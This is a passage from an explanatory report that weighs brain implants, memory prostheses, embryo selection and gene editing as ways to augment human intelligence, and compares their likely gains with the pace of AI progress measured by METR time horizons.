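### Reading silent thoughts

All these systems require the user to attempt a movement. Using inner speech, the silent voice many people hear when they think, would be less tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that inner speech produces a weaker version of the same activity as attempted speech. When three participants silently spoke sentences the researchers gave them, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. Two of them tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the decoder got 26% to 54%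 of the words wrong.

The decoder sometimes picked up words that participants hadn't been asked to produce. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes, the numbers in its output tended to rise as they counted. But when people thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. These results raise privacy concerns, but the decoder is still far from being able to send a complete idea to a computer.

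People can avoid surgery if they accept many more errors. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 uses magnetic fields measured outside the head to work out what healthy volunteers are typing. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the system gets 39% of words wrong on average, and 22% for the best volunteer. The system's language model can also make errors harder to notice. When one volunteer typed "cars are not allowed", the model produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Someone using such a system to direct an AI might send a fluent instruction they never intended.

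### What electrode counts mean

Companies often advertise the number of electrodes in their devices. *Neuralink Has 1,024 Electrodes and 21 Patients* (Mehta, 2026) compares Neuralink's device with Synchron's, which has only 16. Surgeons slide Synchron's device into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so they don't have to open the skull. Live in the Future reports that Paradromics' first long-term human implant, in June 2026, had 421 electrodes. Precision Neuroscience has placed 4,096 electrodes on one person's brain, according to PC Gamer's *A new brain computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink*.

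| Device | Position | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron | Inside a blood vessel | 16 |
| Paradromics | In the cortex | 421 |
| Neuralink | In the cortex | 1,024 |
| Precision | On the brain's surface | 4,096 in one person |
| Columbia University's BISC chip | On the brain's surface | 65,536, of which 1,024 can record at once |

The number of electrodes is a poor guide to performance. An electrode on the brain's surface picks up the combined activity of many neurons, while one inside the cortex may pick up a single cell. Many electrodes also record nothing useful. Hahn (2025) analysed 20 years of data from 14 people with the arrays used in most academic trials, and found spikes on an average of only 35.6% of the electrodes.

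Paradromics says its device transfers more than 200 bits a second, which its *Think Fast* calls over 20 times faster than Neuralink's first reported performance. But the company got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and measuring how much information about the sounds it could recover from their auditory cortex. The test shows that the electrodes can carry a lot of information, but it doesn't show that a person could produce commands at that speed, because the sheep didn't have to decide or communicate anything.

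### How fast people communicate

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages they studied. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, allowing for how predictable it was from the one before.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister gave a lower estimate of about 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general, including typing, playing video games and solving puzzles. English text contains only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the preceding text. A typist who types 120 five-letter words a minute, or 10 letters a second, therefore produces about 10 bits a second. By the same measure, conversation at 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from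 how much context each takes into account.

Neuralink's speech participant produced about 6 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's measure, so implants can still improve before they match ordinary speech. But if people can't decide what to say or do much faster than 10 bits a second, better electrodes will add little beyond that rate. Zheng and Meister predict that even Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

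In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicted that implants would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits a second, and perhaps a million within five years. Neuralink's record two years later was 11.32 bits a second. The company could still improve its hardware a great deal, but to use a million bits a second, a person would have to produce that much information to communicate.

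### Whether more bandwidth would mean better thought

An implant that speeds up output does little for someone who hasn't had an idea yet. A mathematician stuck on a proof, for example, is rarely limited by how fast she can write.

Faster input has a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another supplement to their book, that screens already put information into the brain quickly. A 200,000-word calculus textbook would take about 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute, but most students need months to learn it. They spend most of that time working out what the words mean and practising until they can use the ideas.

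To save that time, an implant would have to create the understanding itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say researchers are far from knowing the "data format" of thoughts, beliefs and experiences. A computer can copy a file because every copy has the same format, but two people who understand calculus learned it through different experiences and probably store it in different patterns of neural connections. An engineer would have to work out how to add calculus to a particular brain and link it to everything that person already knew.

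Pugnet nevertheless expects BCIs to widen the bandwidth "ultimately of the mind itself". A modest version of this might be possible. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview suggested that instant access to facts and calculations would free working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. People already get some of this benefit from paper and chatbots. An implant might add to it by removing the need to stop and look things up, but nobody has tested whether that would help with hard problems.

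### Memory prostheses

The closest result to a cognitive gain comes from a 2018 study of patients with epilepsy by Robert Hampson and colleagues. Doctors had already placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures. The researchers used some of these electrodes to record activity in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories.

Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers recorded both areas while each patient did a memory task, and built a mathematical model of how CA3 activity led to CA1 activity when the patient remembered correctly. Later, as the patient looked at a new picture, the researchers used the model to predict the resulting CA1 activity, and stimulated CA1 in that pattern through the electrodes. Patients then had to pick out the picture from several others. Stimulation improved their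 performance by 37% on this task and by 35% on a later recognition test.

This approach partly avoids the data-format problem, because the researchers copied a pattern from the patient's own brain without needing to know what it meant. For the same reason, it couldn't give someone a memory of something they hadn't seen. It may have helped the hippocampus do its normal job more reliably.

The method's value for healthy people is doubtful. Epilepsy often damages memory, so part of the gain may have come from repairing that damage. In a 2024 study of 14 patients, Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues used fixed patterns of stimulation for particular types of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and picture type. Improvements outnumbered losses by only about two to one, and nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired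 memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

The timing of stimulation seems to matter. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring area made patients' memory worse. Two years later, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated a different area, only when a patient's brain activity suggested that they were about to fail to learn a word, and patients recalled about 15% more words. This may be the most relevant result for healthy people, because everyone's attention lapses sometimes. But these patients also had epilepsy, and preventing lapses would help more with learning a list of words than with understanding a difficult theory.

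An implant has also helped with attention. In 2023 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on five people with lasting effects of serious brain injury. Stimulating an area deep in the brain involved in alertness made them about 32% faster on average at a test of attention and task switching. Again, these patients had lost abilities that healthy people still have.

### Wiring brain areas together

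In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Benson-Tilsen suggests using implants to connect one area of the brain to another. Surgeons would place some electrodes to record neurons in one area and others to stimulate neurons in another. Whenever a recorded neuron fired, a wire or radio link would pass the signal on. He calls the idea pure speculation and wants extensive animal trials before anyone tries it.

He prefers this to adding a computer because programmers don't know which calculations would help a brain think. But neurons already learn to use signals from other neurons, so the brain might learn to use an artificial link if it behaved enough like a natural one.

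Evolution may also have left room for more connections. More than half of the human cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, is white matter, the long fibres that connect distant areas. Only about a tenth of a rodent's brain is white matter. The fibres are bulky, and Benson-Tilsen thinks wires could carry signals in less space. Evolution couldn't have supplied wires, so Algernon's law is only a weak objection here.

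The main difficulty is making enough connections. The bundle that joins the two halves of the brain contains about 200 million fibres. Adding 1,000 artificial connections would increase that by 0.0005%, and adding a million would increase it by 0.5%. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen says current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and guesses that a major improvement in problem-solving would need more than a million. No experiment supports that figure, but a few thousand might make no difference because they would add so little to the connections the brain already has.

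He also proposes a smaller version that would join areas with few natural connections between them, for which tens of thousands of links might be enough. For example, signals from areas involved in abstract thought could go to the visual cortex, so that it could find patterns in ideas. But if Makin and Krakauer are right that an adult brain area can't take on a very different job, the visual cortex might never be able to use those signals.

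Even a million connections might add little. The brain may already have the links it can use, since infants begin with many more connections than they keep. An electrode also lacks most of the chemical signals that neurons exchange, and it can't send different messages to the different cells around it.

### Neurons killed for each one recorded

Pushing electrodes into the cortex kills some of the cells in their path. Meister proposed measuring this damage with the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. A high butcher number might be acceptable in an implant with 1,000 electrodes but not in one with a million.

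If implants killed 10 neurons for every one they recorded, recording a million would kill 10 million, or about 0.06% of the 16 billion in the cortex. But the deaths would be concentrated in the areas that people most wanted to improve. If those areas contained 100 million neurons, they would lose a tenth. The electrodes that deliver the signals would do more damage.

Progress towards a million has been slow. Norman cites an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from 10,000 to a million would take about 49 years. According to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, Neuralink plans to move much faster and have more than 25,000 channels by 2028. Even if it succeeds, it would still need about 40 times as many channels to reach a million, and a way to add them without destroying too much tissue.

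### Linking one brain to another

Benson-Tilsen thinks connecting two people might need a hundredth as many links as connecting areas within one brain. The online essay *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* is more optimistic, arguing that sharing thoughts would be the easiest route to greater intelligence if the hardware existed. It describes text as an inefficient way to pass on an understanding someone has already worked out, but says mixing people's thoughts could cause psychosis or disrupt their sense of who they are.

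The proposal depends on brains learning to interpret one another's activity. That may be easier than writing a program to do it, since both ends of the link can adapt. But two people who share a language already have a code they both understand, and they would have to develop a new one from scratch for the link.

Experiments so far are much simpler. In BrainNet, a study described in Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans*, three people played a game like Tetris. Two of them could see where a falling block had to go, and electrodes on their scalps detected whether they wanted to rotate it. A magnetic pulse passed each answer to the third person, who saw a flash of light for yes. The groups chose correctly about 81% of the time. Each message was a single yes or no, and saying it aloud would have been faster.

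### Bleeding, infection and devices that stop working

Every implant inside the skull carries some risk of bleeding and infection. The best estimates come from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Roughly 1% to 3% of these patients bleed in the brain, though not always with lasting harm, and a few per cent get an infection. Electrodes near the surface may be safer, but far fewer people have had them.

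Early safety results for brain implants are encouraging, but the samples are too small to reassure someone who doesn't need one. A 2023 report on the BrainGate trials covered 14 people who had used implants in the cortex for a total of more than 33 years. None had an infection inside the skull or a permanent increase in disability because of the device. By early 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants and said none had experienced a serious adverse event related to the device. Even if 13% of users would eventually have such an event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 21 people.

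Implants can also move. In Neuralink's first patient, many of the electrode threads, up to 85% according to McGill, pulled out of the brain soon after surgery. Engineers restored much of the patient's cursor control by changing the software. After further changes, signal quality improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to company figures in Tesla Mag.

Researchers disagree about how long good signals last. Patel (2022) reports that most studies of a common type of array found weaker signals and fewer working electrodes within months to a year. Hahn found only a 7% decline in the electrodes that detected spikes over the trials. Hahn's evidence is more systematic, but it doesn't cover how long a company will support the electrodes.

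Implants can outlast the companies that made them. Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave some blind people crude vision. More than 350 people had one when the company ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them. Some users could no longer get repairs, and had to choose between keeping a device that no longer worked in their eye and having more surgery to remove it.

People who got an implant to keep up with AI would face this problem even if its maker stayed in business. Upgrading the implant could mean another operation in tissue that the first operation had scarred. Someone who upgraded every five years would have six operations in 25 years, counting the first, each with a risk of bleeding and infection.

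## How much genetic selection and editing could add

Genes influence how the brain grows, whereas an implant has to work with a brain that has already grown. Natural genetic differences help make some people much more able than others, so a clinic might copy those differences without understanding how they work. Algernon's law is only a weak objection to this. The size of the gain would depend on how well a DNA test can predict IQ and how many embryos or cells a laboratory can choose from.

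### Predicting IQ from DNA

To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. They look at up to a million places where people's DNA commonly differs, and estimate how much higher or lower people with each variant tend to score. If one variant goes with an extra 0.1 IQ points per copy and another with 0.05, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.25 points from the pair. The full score adds up thousands of contributions like these. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method for illnesses.

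Geneticists measure a polygenic score's accuracy by r², the share of the variance in IQ that it predicts. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD.) If r² is 0.10, people whose score is 1 SD above average have an average IQ of about 105, though individuals vary widely around that figure.

Scores published in 2018 predicted about 5% of the variance in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen cites a later one that predicts more than 12%. Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, reports 16.4% for its own score.

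These figures come from comparing unrelated people. Comparing embryos from the same parents is harder, partly because siblings differ less than strangers do. A score can also pick up influences that siblings share. For example, if a variant makes parents more likely to read to their children, people who carry it will often have been read to, because they inherited it from a parent. The variant will therefore help to predict IQ in the population. But it won't help parents choose between two embryos, because they would bring up either child in the same home.

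### The best of ten embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and transfers one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score, the expected gain over a random choice follows from three steps:

1. Across the population, the score's predictions of IQ have an SD of 15 × √r².
2. About half of the genetic variance in a population is between siblings, so the predictions for one couple's embryos have an SD of 15 × √(r²/2).
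3. The highest of n embryos is, on average, z(n) of these SDs above the couple's average. Here z(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

Putting these together gives:

gain = 15 × z(n) × √(r²/2)

For ten embryos, z(n) is 1.54. With an r² of 0.10, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. z(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only roughly double the gain. A predictor that explained four times as much of the variance would also double it.

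The r² in the formula should include only genetic effects that distinguish siblings. If a score explains 10% of the variance but half of that comes from differences between families, r² should be 0.05, and the gain from selecting among ten embryos falls to 3.7 points.

Many embryos also never become children. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40, according to figures in Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. Others fail to implant or end in miscarriage. The table shows what happens to a couple who start with ten embryos.

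| What happens to the ten embryos | Gain if r² is 0.10 | Gain if r² is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them could become a child | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Five have the wrong number of chromosomes | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Five have the wrong number, and each of the others has an even chance of leading to a birth | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |

The last row assumes that the clinic transfers one embryo at a time, starting with the best, and that the couple eventually has a child.

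Losses can be larger than this. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen (2016) estimated that using the best polygenic score then available to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points. When he modelled losses at every stage of IVF, using data from two groups of patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

### From 11 points to 3

The best-known early estimate was much higher. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) put the average gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 11.5 points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their table, they assumed an SD of 7.5 points among siblings and multiplied it by 1.54. A score would have to predict half of all the variance in IQ to produce the same result in the formula above. Karavani and colleagues point out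 that the estimate assumes a score can capture everything people inherit. It is therefore a rough upper limit for ten embryos, and no existing score comes close to it.

Karavani and colleagues estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ using the polygenic scores available in 2019. They took DNA and cognitive test results from 919 young Greek men, paired the men's genomes at random as if they were couples, and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. The score predicted 4.3% of the variance in the men's test results. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average. With five embryos, a more typical number for one round of IVF, the average gain was about 2.5 points.

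Parents can't count on their child getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a hypothetical polygenic score that predicted IQ much better than current ones, giving an average gain of 6 points. A child from the chosen embryo would have a 95% chance of an IQ between about 88 and 125, and a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

They also looked at 28 large families with an average of nearly ten adult children each. They used height, which polygenic scores predict far better than they predict IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the families and was shorter than the siblings' average in 5.

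The geneticist Sasha Gusev reached a similar conclusion about IQ in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Using a large study of siblings, he estimated that a perfect score based on common variants could explain at most 14% of the variance. Choosing from ten embryos with such a score would gain about 6 points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by an average of 8 points.

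### What Herasight claims

Herasight's own validation study tested its score on 4,642 pairs of adult siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The company had excluded these siblings from the data it used to build the score. The score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 in comparisons between siblings. It therefore kept most of its predictive power in the sibling comparison, which is the relevant one for choosing among embryos.

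Herasight then adjusted for measurement error in the test, which has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their two results correlate at only about 0.6. If the genetic score predicts real ability, errors in the test will make the score look less accurate than it is. After the correction, Herasight estimated a sibling correlation of 0.46, which by the formula would mean a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos, compared with about 6 without the correction.

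The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents care about ability more than about one short test. By the same reasoning, Gusev's ceiling may be too low, since imperfect tests would have reduced his estimate. But before the correction, Herasight's score predicts nearly 13% of the variance between siblings, very close to Gusev's ceiling of 14%. Either the company has already found most of what common variants can predict, or one of the two figures is inaccurate.

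Outsiders can't check the accuracy of Herasight's score by rebuilding it, because the company keeps its method secret. One of the three reviewers of Herasight's study strongly recommended rejecting it unless the company published the full method. The editors accepted the study but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the headline accuracy. Herasight repeated its analysis with a score built from public data, which supports its general argument about siblings but not the accuracy of its product.

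The score also works less well for people whose ancestors weren't European. In a sample of American children, its effect was about a third smaller among African Americans and about 40% smaller among East Asian Americans, though the sample included only 136 East Asian Americans. For these groups, a gain of 7 points would shrink to between 4 and 5.

Even if all of Herasight's claims are right, a gain of 7 IQ points is weak augmentation. Assuming that siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 11 points, the chosen child would outscore a randomly conceived sibling only about 70% of the time. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview pointed out that sperm donation could do more. The reader's rule of thumb is that children keep about half of their parents' average advantage, so a donor with an IQ of 160 and a woman with an IQ of 100 would have children averaging 115. But the child would not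 be genetically related to the woman's partner, and few men have an IQ of 160.

### Choosing chromosomes

A whole embryo with an excellent copy of chromosome 3 may have a poor copy of chromosome 7, and across all 46 chromosomes much of the good and bad luck cancels out. Choosing each chromosome separately would avoid this.

Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on one, usually after the two have swapped some segments. A laboratory might instead select the better copy of each chromosome from each parent. Each choice would add little because there are only two options, but the gains would add up. If longer chromosomes hold proportionately more of the relevant variants, the total gain would be about 3.6 SDs of the polygenic score, compared with about 1.1 SDs from choosing the best of ten embryos. With a score that predicts 10% of the variance in IQ (an r² of 0.10), choosing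 chromosomes would add about 17 IQ points. Branwen suggests a gain of about 2 SDs of IQ, or 30 points, which would require a score that predicts about a third of the variance.

Nobody has a practical way to do chromosome selection. Reading all the DNA in a sperm destroys the sperm, and moving whole chromosomes between human cells without damaging them would be much harder than testing an embryo. Benson-Tilsen still includes it among the methods he thinks could produce strong augmentation.

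### Breeding generations in the laboratory

Instead of choosing once from a very large number of embryos, a laboratory could choose many times from a small number. Shulman and Bostrom call this iterated embryo selection. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes them, it has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
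3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make more embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough, then use the final embryos to have children.

The first round would gain about 5 points with ten embryos from each pairing and an r² of 0.10. Ten rounds would take up to five years and gain about 50 points if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would probably gain less, because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Starting with many donors would provide more variation and reduce inbreeding, but the children would be only distantly related to each donor. The bioethicist Robert Sparrow calls the process "in vitro eugenics" in an abstract reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

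The score would also become less accurate with each round. Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers, which people usually inherit along with a nearby variant that affects the brain. Each time a cell makes eggs or sperm, its chromosomes swap segments, which separates some markers from those variants. Livestock breeders can correct for this by measuring their new animals and updating the score. A laboratory working with embryos wouldn't know how much accuracy its score had lost until the resulting children were old enough to take an IQ test.

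The main obstacle to iterated embryo selection is turning human stem cells into healthy eggs and sperm, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry of that name. Branwen guesses that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. He thinks the method is more than ten years away and may not be feasible for decades.

Benson-Tilsen prefers a version without embryos, called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each with half the usual number of chromosomes. A laboratory would make ordinary cultured cells go through meiosis, select the best of the resulting half-sets of chromosomes, fuse them into new cells and repeat the process. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could provide more than 10 SDs of selection in a few months for roughly $100,000, if someone works out how to do it.

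### Testing the estimate of 50 points

Benson-Tilsen estimates that raising the score by those 10 SDs should raise IQ by more than 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. A score that predicts more than 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of more than one-third (a third squared is about 11%), so each SD added to the score should add more than a third of an SD to IQ.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 12% comes from comparing people in the general population. If only half of it reflects effects that distinguish siblings, the same selection would add about 37 points. If Herasight's corrected figure is right, it would add 68. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, even if the method works.

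A more serious problem is that researchers know how the polygenic score relates to IQ only within the ordinary range, and the estimate extends that relationship in a straight line far beyond it. On a bell curve, about one person in 130 billion trillion would have a score 10 SDs above average, so nobody has ever come close.

The line will stay straight only if the effects of the variants add up. Within the ordinary range, they mostly seem to. Capalbo and colleagues say that variants in polygenic scores interact little, if at all. Herasight also found no sign that its score worked differently in richer and poorer families. But interactions that hardly matter in ordinary people could matter a great deal in someone with thousands of changes in the same direction. For example, if many variants each slightly strengthen the same brain signal, a few more of them might help most people, but hundreds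 more could push the signal well past its best level.

Farm animals give some reason for optimism. Breeders have raised growth and milk production far beyond the original animals' range, so small genetic effects can keep adding up to large changes. But breeding has also caused serious health problems in broiler chickens and dairy cattle, as Karavani and colleagues note. It at least removed animals too sick to reproduce, a check that ten generations in a dish would lack.

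Even if the estimate is right, it falls well short of Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SD, an IQ of 205. Children with an average IQ of 150 would still vary, because the score leaves most of the variance unexplained. If they varied about as much as other people with the same score do, roughly one in 20,000 would reach 205. That is far more than would occur without selection, but producing a thousand such people would take about 20 million children. If the score were better, with an r² of 0.25, the same 10 SDs of selection would add 75 points.

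### Genes that affect several traits

Many genetic variants influence more than one trait. Variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia, according to research that Karavani and colleagues cite.

Herasight looked for such side effects in American children aged 9 and 10. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention problems and psychosis, and no more autistic symptoms than other children. The results are reassuring for parents choosing between a few embryos, but they are weaker evidence about illnesses that appear later, such as anorexia, which seldom starts before the teenage years.

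Among adult siblings in Herasight's data, the one with the higher score was slightly less neurotic on average, and the two were about equally happy. Within the ordinary range, then, the data don't support a complaint from one reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview that the genetic plans would produce highly intelligent, highly depressed people.

A side effect too small to notice in ordinary selection could become important after extreme selection. Suppose a disorder affects 1% of people, and each SD of the polygenic score for IQ raises the underlying tendency towards it by 0.05 SD. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the risk to about 1.15%. Increasing the score by 10 SDs would raise the risk to 3.4%, and a stronger link would raise it much further.

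A laboratory could select against the disorder at the same time, but every extra goal weakens the selection for the others. Karavani and colleagues show that selecting for four unrelated traits of equal importance halves the gain in each, compared with selecting for that trait alone. The laboratory could protect only against problems it had a good score for.

### Editing many variants at once

Editing could give an embryo variants that neither parent has. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. The cell changes the DNA as it repairs the cut. Newer editors can change single letters without cutting both strands. Editing for intelligence would be multiplex editing, which makes many changes in one procedure.

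Editing embryos requires knowing which variants themselves affect the brain. A marker is good enough for choosing between embryos, because the chosen embryo also inherits the neighbouring DNA, but editing only the marker would do nothing. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016), a set of notes that Branwen has since abandoned as obsolete, compares editing with selection and argues that editing has the large advantage of being able to work on a single embryo.

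A large gain in IQ would require many edits because each variant has such a small effect. If an average helpful variant added 0.15 IQ points, a gain of 50 points would take more than 330 edits. Even if each edit had a 99% chance of being made without error, the chance of making them all without error would be less than 4%. At 99.9% per edit, it would be about 72%, which is still too low to justify the risk to a child.

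Several things can go wrong:

- An off-target edit changes DNA that merely resembles the target. It might do nothing, or it might disable a gene that protects against cancer.
- The cut itself can cause damage. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported an attempt to repair a gene for blindness in human embryos. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and some embryos lost a large part of the chromosome or all of it.
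- An embryo can start dividing before the editor has finished, so that some of its cells carry the edit and others don't. Biologists call this mosaicism. A test on a few cells could look perfect while the cells that go on to form the brain are unedited or damaged.

The child could also pass a mistake on to later generations.

Editing stem cells instead of embryos would avoid much of this danger. A laboratory could edit a large number of cells, read the DNA of their descendants, and keep only a line with all the intended edits and no unintended ones. Every cell of an embryo made from that line would start with the same checked genome.

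But even a stem cell with a perfect genome may not produce a healthy embryo. Cells also have an epigenetic state, the chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have different patterns of marks, and a healthy embryo needs both. Cells grown in a dish often have the wrong ones. Cloning shows how much this matters. A clone starts with a working genome from an adult cell, but the egg has to reset that cell's marks. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

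Benson-Tilsen considers getting cells into the right epigenetic state the main bottleneck for germline engineering. Scientists don't fully know which state leads to healthy development, and they can't reliably produce it. As a partial solution, he mentions using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already have the right epigenetic marks. That would limit how many rounds of selection or editing a laboratory could do.

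### Editing an adult's brain

Editing adults would avoid the problem of epigenetic state, and the person could consent. Pearce's biointelligence explosion depends on this kind of editing. A harmless virus or a tiny ball of fat would carry a gene editor into the brain to change hundreds of genetic variants in as many neurons as possible.

The first difficulty in editing an adult brain is delivering the editor to its neurons. An embryo starts as one cell, whereas an adult brain has billions of neurons behind a barrier that blocks most large molecules in the blood. If an editor reached 40% of the neurons and made 60% of the intended changes in each, the brain would get only 24% of the edits. A second dose might not help much, because the immune system can learn to attack the virus that carries the editor. Editors also damage some DNA, and the brain does not replace most neurons that die.

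Even with perfect delivery, editing an adult's brain would come too late for many variants. Some affect how the brain forms before birth or in childhood, and the genes involved may no longer be active in an adult. Benson-Tilsen also lists missed periods of childhood learning and accumulated damage as limits on adult editing. He therefore intends his ceiling of 2 or 3 SDs to be optimistic. The ceiling is based only on judgement, because no one has measured a gain in intelligence from editing a healthy adult's brain.

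### What companies can do in 2026

Parents can already buy embryo selection for IQ. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* announced a method that reconstructs each embryo's genome from the parents' full genomes and data from a routine test for abnormal chromosomes, so couples can get the company's predictions through their ordinary IVF clinic. Their availability doesn't show that they are accurate enough to be worth buying. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses that testing the predictions on siblings is especially important for these companies, because their customers are comparing genomes from one family.

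*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that screening is still not standard care and that professional societies have warned against using it yet. Capalbo and colleagues, whose review has the support of Europe's main society for reproductive medicine, recommend that clinics offer polygenic screening only as part of research. They worry that fertile couples will go through IVF unnecessarily and that clinics will discard healthy embryos. They were writing about screening for disease, for which the case is stronger than it is for IQ.

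Some of the marketing goes well beyond the evidence. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a tool that made a child three times as likely to get into MIT. They consider the industry dangerously underregulated. In the United States, companies can sell embryo scores without a regulator's approval.

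Lab-grown eggs and sperm would make selection more powerful, but they aren't ready for patients. Japanese researchers turned mouse skin cells into eggs and bred healthy mice from them in 2016. Human cells have proved harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard half their chromosomes, and fertilised them. About 9% developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect the first birth from human eggs or sperm made from stem cells in about 2033, according to *iterated embryo selection*.

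Embryo editing has attracted money but is further from use. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and Sam Altman was reportedly among its backers. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to edit embryos, and both say they aim to prevent inherited disease, which might need only one edit, and not to raise intelligence, which would need hundreds. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that editing many sites in the genome at once "may be quite a few years away". He expects selection to come first, and sees lab-grown eggs as a priority because they would give parents more embryos to choose from. A 2025 analysis by the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues reported predictions that editing many variants in human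 embryos will become feasible within three decades.

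## Whether augmented people could keep pace with AI

A child born from an embryo chosen today will take about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies train new models every few months. These timescales can be compared even though the improvements have no common unit, since IQ only ranks people against one another and AI tests only measure success at the tasks someone picked. People who improve more slowly than AI might remain useful alongside it, provided that a person and an AI together still do better than the AI alone.

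### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate on the curve is 50%.

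METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. Progress has been faster since 2024, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at a stricter standard of 80% success, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

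A model with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour professional task. METR timed people who were new to each task, and someone who already knew the job would often have been quicker. The tasks are also well-defined problems that a computer can mark, and models do much worse when a person judges the whole result. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer, more open-ended tasks.

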